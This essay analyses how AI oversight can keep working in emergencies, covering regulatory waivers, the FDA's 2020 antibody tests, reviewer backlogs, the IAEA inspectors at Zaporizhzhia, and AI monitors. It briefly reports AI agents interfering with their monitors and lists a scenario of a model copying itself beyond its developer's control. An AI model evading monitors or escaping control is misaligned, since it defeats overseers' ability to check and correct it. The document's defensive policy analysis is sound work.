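| AI Act, Article 5 (live facial recognition) | Police start; judge or independent authority decides | Urgent case within the three permitted purposes | Request within 24 hours | Notice of each use to two regulators; annual reports | Stop at once; delete data and results |
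| AI Act, Article 26(10) (recorded footage) | Police start; judge or administrative authority decides | Search for a particular suspect or convicted person; no emergency needed | Request within 48 hours | Police file; annual reports | Stop at once; delete linked personal data |
| M-25-21 | Agency's chief AI officer | More risk overall, or an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations | No fixed end date | Central record, report to budget office, publication | No later approval needed |
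| Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | None | Notice to Congress within 30 days | No later approval needed |

The European provisions are stricter as written, mainly because a refusal has consequences. Oversight of the two American waivers depends on someone noticing the record and objecting. But none of the European provisions that allow action before approval sets a deadline for when the approver must decide, and the 48-hour rule does not take effect for another year. Little is known about how any of these exemptions works in a real emergency, so an older case from outside AI is a better test.

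### Antibody tests in the spring of 2020

On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests, which check blood for signs of a past infection, without its authorisation. The companies had to check the tests themselves, notify the agency and state that it had not reviewed them. Nobody had to review the tests afterwards, so the policy was closer to a skip exemption than an act-first one. Within weeks, well over 100 tests were on sale.

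Some of the antibody tests were poor. In *Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 serology assays reveals a range of test performance*, Whitman, Hiatt and colleagues (2020) tried 12 antibody tests on blood taken before the pandemic, which could not contain antibodies to the new virus. Specificity, the share of these samples that a test correctly called negative, ranged from 84.3% to 100%.

A specificity of 95% isn't good when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have had COVID-19 and the test finds 90% of them.

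| Specificity | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | 45 | about 48 | 51% |
| 84.3% | 45 | about 149 | 77% |

With the weakest test, about three-quarters of the people who tested positive would never have had the virus. Some might have thought they were immune and taken fewer precautions.

The FDA had reasons to move quickly. Critics had just attacked it for being too slow to let laboratories test for the virus itself, and researchers needed antibody tests to estimate how far the virus had spread. The agency told people not to use antibody tests as the only basis for a diagnosis. In mid-March few Americans had recovered from COVID-19, so blood known to contain antibodies was scarce.

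That last point explains why it was hard to measure how many infections a test would miss. It doesn't excuse the false positives, because laboratories had plenty of blood from before the pandemic. If the FDA had required companies to submit results from 100 of those older samples, it would have exposed the worst tests without a long delay. It could also have limited early sales to research use.

On 4 May, seven weeks after the first policy, the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation and submit their data, generally within ten business days. It also required antibody tests to have at least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The new policy set no deadline for the FDA's review. It was an act-first exemption because companies could keep selling while the FDA reviewed their applications.

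The reversal required independent data. The National Cancer Institute tested products for the FDA on a standard set of 110 blood samples, 30 with antibodies and 80 without. This still gave only a rough estimate of accuracy. A test that wrongly flagged four of the 80 antibody-free samples would just reach 95% specificity, but its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 99%. More samples would have narrowed the range but required more blood and laboratory time.

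It also needed reviewers. By 4 May the FDA had authorised 12 antibody tests, and more than 200 were at some stage of review. At a rate of 12 every seven weeks, authorising 200 would have taken more than two years. The FDA could go faster by moving staff, and it could reject bad applications or drop abandoned ones without a full review. But reviewers working on antibody tests were not available for other urgent products. The agency had also stopped most factory inspections that March, so it could check fewer manufacturers' claims in person.

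Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA's device centre and its diagnostics office, wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021 that the March policy was flawed and that, with hindsight, they would not have let companies sell the tests without FDA authorisation. By then the agency had removed more than 200 tests from its public list. Some of these may have been accurate, since the agency also removed tests when companies failed to apply for authorisation. The FDA had no quick way to find everyone who had already received a wrong result.

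### When the checker is short of staff too

An exemption that allows an AI system to be used before it is approved relies on someone being free to review it soon afterwards. The emergency that justifies the exemption may also leave too few reviewers. Unchecked systems then stay in use, and their users have little reason to complain about the delay. When approval has to come first, a shortage of reviewers keeps systems out of use, and the people waiting for them complain.

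Suppose an authority can decide ten requests a day and normally receives eight. An emergency halves its staff and raises requests to 15 a day. After 30 days, 300 requests are waiting. If the rules allow deployment before approval, all 300 systems could be running. If the authority would have refused one in ten, 30 unsuitable systems could be in use, and nobody knows which. When staffing and requests return to normal, the authority can clear only two old requests a day, so the backlog lasts another 150 days. For systems at the back of the queue, deploying before approval is in practice much the same as skipping the check.

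The EU's market surveillance authorities could face this problem under Article 46, since many countries were late in setting them up. The Omnibus cites that delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The 15-day period for objections has a similar weakness, because a permission stands if officials in Brussels and the other capitals are too busy to read the notice, just as if they had agreed to it.

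## What would keep oversight working in an emergency

A severe emergency can lead to stronger oversight afterwards, even if it weakens oversight at the time. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. They think binding international rules on AI are nearly impossible now, because the US and China each put national advantage first. A serious AI crisis could change that by making inaction worse than cooperation. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, countries agreed to safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, they raised banks' capital requirements and created the Financial Stability Board, through which national authorities coordinate.

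Wilkinson and colleagues also found that this works best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries could act quickly because they already had staff and powers. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, but some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and the response left few lasting arrangements for dealing with similar threats.

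Three case studies can't show how often a crisis leads to reform. But the finding about existing institutions fits the AI agent incidents of 2026, when the European Commission could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic only because legislators had already given it that power. A crisis may bring a regulator political support but not the staff or data to use it.

### Keeping overseers at work

A continuity plan names the functions an organisation must keep running in a crisis and the people who run them. To protect AI oversight, it would have to list specific jobs, such as reading incident reports and ordering a system's suspension, with a deputy for each. The deputies would cover for lost staff, and a rule against moving the named people to other work would keep their attention on oversight. The plan takes little work to write, but following it leaves the emergency effort without those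 people.

Earlier cases show two ways that a plan naming the staff who will keep oversight running in an emergency can fail. Many of Facebook's reviewers were well enough to work in 2020 but couldn't reach sensitive material from home, so a plan also has to ensure that staff can access what they need. The US homeland security department's list of "essential" staff does not protect them from furlough, so a plan also needs legal force. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026) recommend choosing a lead institution in advance for each type of AI crisis, which they expect to cost almost nothing extra.

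China has published emergency guidelines for companies that run generative AI services. The guidelines ask companies to prepare beforehand, monitor continuously, act quickly and assess their response afterwards, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They mainly concern incidents in the AI service itself, such as tampering with a model. A company could probably follow them and still have no plan for an emergency outside the service, such as an epidemic that sent half its monitoring staff home.

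Reserve staff are people with other jobs who have trained to step in. In the invented office described earlier, an emergency removed four of ten reviewers and raised daily cases from 1,000 to 1,300. Five fully trained reserves would have prevented any backlog, since 11 reviewers can handle 1,320 cases a day. If the reserves worked at half the usual speed, the backlog would reach 8,400 after 30 days instead of 17,400, and clearing it would take 42 days instead of 87. If each reserve practised for two days a month, the five together would spend ten working days a month, or about half of one full-time job. That is little time for simple reviews, but training reserves would be much harder for work like foreign drug inspections, which investigators need two to three years to learn.

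Regulators can also lend each other staff. The best evidence comes from the 1980s, when risky investments at some American savings institutions grew faster than elsewhere until borrowed supervisors arrived. Sharing staff works less well when the same emergency affects everyone, as in 2020, when European drug inspectors had also cut back their travel. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the AI safety institutes of allied countries form joint rapid-response teams, like those that health and cybersecurity agencies already use. These countries would need to agree beforehand on who may see a company's confidential data, or visiting staff could be delayed waiting for permission.

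Legislatures can also protect funding in advance. During the October 2025 shutdown, *Congress Needs to Shutdown-Proof CISA*, an article from the technology think tank ITIF, proposed two ways to fund CISA, the US cyber agency, that would depend less on yearly votes. CISA could charge states for services it now provides free, such as monitoring for software flaws, and Congress could give states grants to pay for them. Alternatively, a small fee on internet domain names could fund the agency permanently.

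Bank fees keep American bank examiners at work in every shutdown, which is good evidence that independent funding prevents furloughs. The domain fee seems better suited to oversight than voluntary payments, because states would gladly buy a service that protects them but few organisations would volunteer to pay for someone to check whether they had obeyed an order. Neither proposal would have prevented the job cuts that had already removed about 1,000 people from CISA. Congress might also object that it supervises the agency through yearly funding votes. A reserve that covered three months of core work would have outlasted the 75-day lapse of 2026 and left Congress in control.

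Legal protections can lapse along with funding. On 30 September 2025, just before the shutdown, a law that protected companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats expired. ITIF warned that companies would stop sharing this information. If they did, even a fully staffed CISA would have had less information about threats.

### Keeping data and checks going

A second channel lets overseers receive data when the usual route fails. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency lines between AI companies and governments, and diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A telephone number with someone always on duty is cheap. It might have prevented the day and a half that OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat unread, though not the 83 days before OpenAI sent it. A secure route for large files costs more, needs regular tests, and should use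 different software from the main route. After hackers read American bank supervisors' e-mail, their file-transfer system was an obvious alternative, until a flaw forced the supervisors to take that offline as well.

When rules are relaxed, the simplest protection is to make each exemption expire and to record it in a log that outsiders can read. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to start only under conditions set in advance, with limits that judges can enforce. The powers could also end when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a waiver that starts when a government declares an epidemic could stop when the declaration ends, or after 60 days if that comes sooner. Renewing the waiver would take some of officials' time, but it would also make them consider whether they still needed it.

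A stricter rule would restrict an AI system automatically when its required checks lapse. Some AI developers have adopted similar "if-then commitments", which require a set safety measure once a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability. For example, if nobody had reviewed a sample of a benefit system's decisions for 14 days, the agency could not extend the system to new offices. After 30 days without a review, a person would have to approve every refusal. The rule would apply whether the reviewers were ill, busy or locked out. It would not help if the emergency changed conditions so that the checks still took place but gave misleading results.

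The main drawback of a lapse rule is that people may lose a service when they need it most. YouTube rejected a similar restriction on its software in 2020 because more harmful videos would have stayed up. The rule therefore suits systems with a tolerable fallback, such as clerks who can process claims by hand. The rule could also be unfair to a company whose regulator had stopped working, so the company should be able to satisfy it by hiring an approved outside auditor. Someone must still have the authority to enforce the restriction, as the committee at Michigan's hospital did. No one seems to have tested such a rule for AI.

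An office also needs a plan for clearing its backlog, starting with the riskiest cases. Suppose the invented office can identify 870 high-risk cases among its 17,400 overdue ones. With capacity for 200 old cases a day, it could review all 870 in under five days, then spend three days reviewing 600 of the others, chosen at random. If it found no serious mistakes in that sample, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 200 of the remaining cases contained one. It might then close those cases without review, finishing in about a week instead of 87 days. Up to about 80 serious mistakes could go uncorrected, which might be acceptable for late-payment notices but not for refusals of medical care.

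### The inspectors who stayed at Zaporizhzhia

Overseers can also avoid losing access by keeping inspectors on site before and during an emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, has done this at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, a six-reactor plant on the front line that Russian forces seized in March 2022. A team of 14 arrived on 1 September 2022. Six stayed at first, and two were to remain for the longer term, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA leaves six specialists at Zaporizhia NPP*. The agency has kept people there ever since. Karpenko (2026), in *На ЗАЭС прошла очередная ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ*, reported for Russian state media that the 37th team, of four people, took over in November 2026.

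Ukraine's own nuclear regulator lost nearly all of its access to the Zaporizhzhia plant. By April 2023 its inspection unit for Zaporizhzhia was working from another plant, in southern Ukraine, and waiting to return, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Oleh Korikov* (2023). Zaporizhzhia no longer sent the regulator live radiation data or communicated with it officially. In its report for 2024, summarised in UNN's *Ukraine does not have complete information about the situation*, the regulator said that the IAEA's limited reports were its only source of data and that it couldn't properly investigate events at the plant. Russia's regulator began inspecting two of the plant's reactors for Russian licences in June 2025, although the United Nations does not recognise Russia's claim to the territory.

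The IAEA team could see much more than Ukraine's regulator could, but the plant's Russian-controlled management decided where the team could go. This table shows the team's access in the summer of 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025).

| Subject | What the team could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Reactor halls, control rooms, fuel stores and parts of the turbine halls | The western part of all six turbine halls, where troops blocked the way |
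| Spare parts | Two warehouses on the site | The central warehouse, closed to it since July 2024 |
| Power | One switchyard and tests of emergency generators | A second switchyard and any plans to connect to Russia's grid |
| Staff | Numbers in the control rooms, and many conversations | Full details of qualifications, and conversations that security staff prevented |
| Attacks | Explosions, gunfire and spent cartridges | Damage to the training centre after a reported drone attack |

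The team also took its own radiation measurements, and the plant shared readings from its monitoring stations several times a week. Calls to headquarters on a common encrypted service stopped working at the plant, although the service still worked elsewhere in Ukraine. This was only an inconvenience because the team still had internet access, but it shows why inspectors need more than one way to report.

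When the plant lost a backup power line in February 2026, the IAEA team wanted to see the damage at a switchyard, but the plant had refused it entry there for several years, ReliefWeb reported. Rotating the team was also difficult. One rotation in 2023 was more than three weeks late, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA head announces rotation of agency's mission to ZNPP*.

The IAEA can report what it sees at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant but can't give the plant orders. Oleh Korikov, Ukraine's chief nuclear inspector, told RBC-Ukraine that the agency's presence did not prevent the people running the plant from making "irresponsible and unpredictable decisions". Conditions have also worsened. The plant had lost all outside power nine times by July 2025 and 28 times by late November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*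 (2026). Each time, it had to rely on diesel generators to cool its fuel.

Still, the agency has arranged local ceasefires so that crews could repair power lines, which it probably could not have done by reporting from a distance. APA's *IAEA* (2026) reported that the ninth ceasefire took effect in early December. *UK statement on Ukraine to IAEA Board of Governors* (Farrey, 2026) called the inspectors' presence "indispensable" for reducing risks and for independent reporting. No similar plant went without inspectors, so nobody can measure how much risk they removed. Keeping all six reactors shut down may have done more for safety than the inspectors did. The IAEA understands that none will restart while the plant remains in danger, a condition that resembles the lapse rule proposed for AI.

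### Would resident inspectors work for AI?

Resident inspectors at an AI company would not need to travel in an emergency, and they would already know the staff and systems. One of the American bills proposed in 2026 would place government evaluators inside companies. The number of inspectors needed looks manageable. By August 2025 the IAEA had spent 474 person-months at five Ukrainian nuclear sites over about three years, equivalent to roughly 13 people working continuously. A similar effort at five AI companies would take nearly half of the American testing centre's 30 or so employees, so the centre would have to grow.

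An AI system is harder to inspect than a reactor. A company can run copies of a model in several data centres, and looking at the servers doesn't show how the model behaves. An inspector would need to search the logs, run tests the company didn't choose, and interview engineers in private. The IAEA had to negotiate access to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant during a war. An AI regulator could have its access rights written into law in peacetime, along with the power to order a system's suspension, which the IAEA lacks.

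Inspectors who live on site may also come to see things as their hosts do. The IAEA has changed its team about every six weeks on average, which limits this risk. About half of its staff have served on more than one mission in Ukraine, so the agency has also kept some experience.

### Deciding what to prepare

Governments can't afford every measure or predict which AI emergency will come. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for a virus that spread widely through people without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore apply capability-based planning to AI. Planners using this method ask what a government must be able to do across many possible crises, without first deciding which is most likely.

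Their method begins with varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. In each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This is meant to avoid the bias of an earlier American list, in which 12 of 15 disaster scenarios concerned terrorism.

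A capability combines an action and a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity from 1 (national) to 3 (a threat to humanity's existence). These invented ratings are for containing a deployed AI system.

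| Scenario | Needed | No substitute | Effectiveness | Side effects | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into cloud servers | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A chatbot helps someone make a pathogen | Yes | No | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A model copies itself beyond its developer's control | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Officials misuse a surveillance system | Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its aims. These are the paper's rules and their results for the invented ratings.

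| Rule | Condition | Scenarios that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Needed, effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Load-bearing | No substitute, effectiveness at least 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Worst case | No substitute, effectiveness at least 2, severity 3 | 1 of 4 |

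In the pilot, coordination within a government and between countries ranked highest under most rules. If that result held up, governments could start with coordination without first agreeing on how much risk to accept. But under the "decisive only" rule, coordination within government met the condition in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system ranked highest at 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a government that had built most of them might still fail.

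These results are tentative. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Rating all 65 in each of 28 scenarios, with up to five judgements per rating, would require one person to make as many as 9,100 judgements. Many would be informed guesses, because no government has yet tried to contain a runaway AI system.

The method assumes a competent government and does not measure how many staff a particular government has, or how many would be at work during the emergency. Planners could fix this by adding another yes-or-no feature to the scenarios for whether the emergency has also removed many of the overseers. They might then find that a capability a full office could improvise needs to be prepared in advance.

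### Exercises with half the staff missing

Exercises can test whether these plans work. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis, so that decision-makers get used to working together. Nuclear plants hold more realistic exercises. In June 2025 the IAEA watched a two-day exercise at Ukraine's Khmelnytskyy plant that simulated shelling, a fire, casualties and a radioactive release. The organisations performed well, but the exercise still revealed several things to improve.

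An emergency exercise for AI should test the overseers with fewer people and less time, because testing only the model would miss the problems in most of the cases described earlier. An agency could take 1,000 old decisions by its AI system, plant 50 serious errors among them, and ask a full team of ten to review them over a normal day. On another day, it could use a similar set, send four of the reviewers home without warning, and close the main data channel. If the full team found 45 errors and the smaller one found 25, managers would have reason to think that the remaining reviewers had kept up by checking less carefully. Managers should also time how long a warning takes to reach someone who can restrict the system.

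Using old cases keeps the exercise from harming anyone, but the exercise still takes reviewers away from current work. In an office of ten, two days would take up to 20 working days of staff time, which seems reasonable once a year. But reviewers who know they are in an exercise may be unusually careful, so the result is likely to overstate how well they would do in a real emergency.

### AI monitors in place of people

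The most tempting replacement for absent overseers is more AI. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads a system's outputs and flags suspicious ones. It does not fall ill or go on furlough, and an operator can run more copies during a surge. It can also read far more than people can. OpenAI had to look back over billions of agent runs to find the Medicare breach. Suppose a monitor reads one billion runs and flags one in 100,000. People would then have 10,000 runs to examine. At half an hour each, this would take 5,000 hours, which a small team could finish in a few months. Without the monitor, checking every run at the same pace would keep about 250,000 people busy for a year.

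A monitor can fail at the same time as the system it watches. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure at the major AI providers could disrupt services from banking to food distribution. If an AI system and its monitor are each unavailable 1% of the time, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year if their failures are unrelated, but for nearly 88 hours if they depend on the same provider and always fail together. An outage of both may do little harm if the system stops. But if people rely on it, they will have to do its work by hand, and those who knew how may have left.

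Shared blind spots are worse, because the system keeps running. The share of harmful outputs that get past two checks is:

Share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

A separate monitor helps less the more its mistakes overlap with those of the system's built-in filter. Suppose a system produces 10,000 harmful outputs, and the filter and monitor each miss 10% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, 100 outputs get past both. If the monitor misses half of what the filter missed, 500 get through. If the two use the same model and make the same mistakes, 1,000 get through, so the monitor adds nothing. Shared mistakes are more likely in an emergency, because both may receive data unlike their training data. An AI agent may also interfere with its monitor, as some of OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

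AI monitors can help a reduced staff oversee more outputs, but they are a poor substitute for human reviewers. Operators can lower the risk of relying on a monitor by using one from a different developer, running it on different servers, and having people check a random sample that includes outputs the monitor passed. Checking 100 outputs a day at four minutes each would take one person less than seven hours. The monitor should also send a regular signal that it is working. If the signal stops, the operator should treat this as a lapsed check and restrict the system until a person has found out why.
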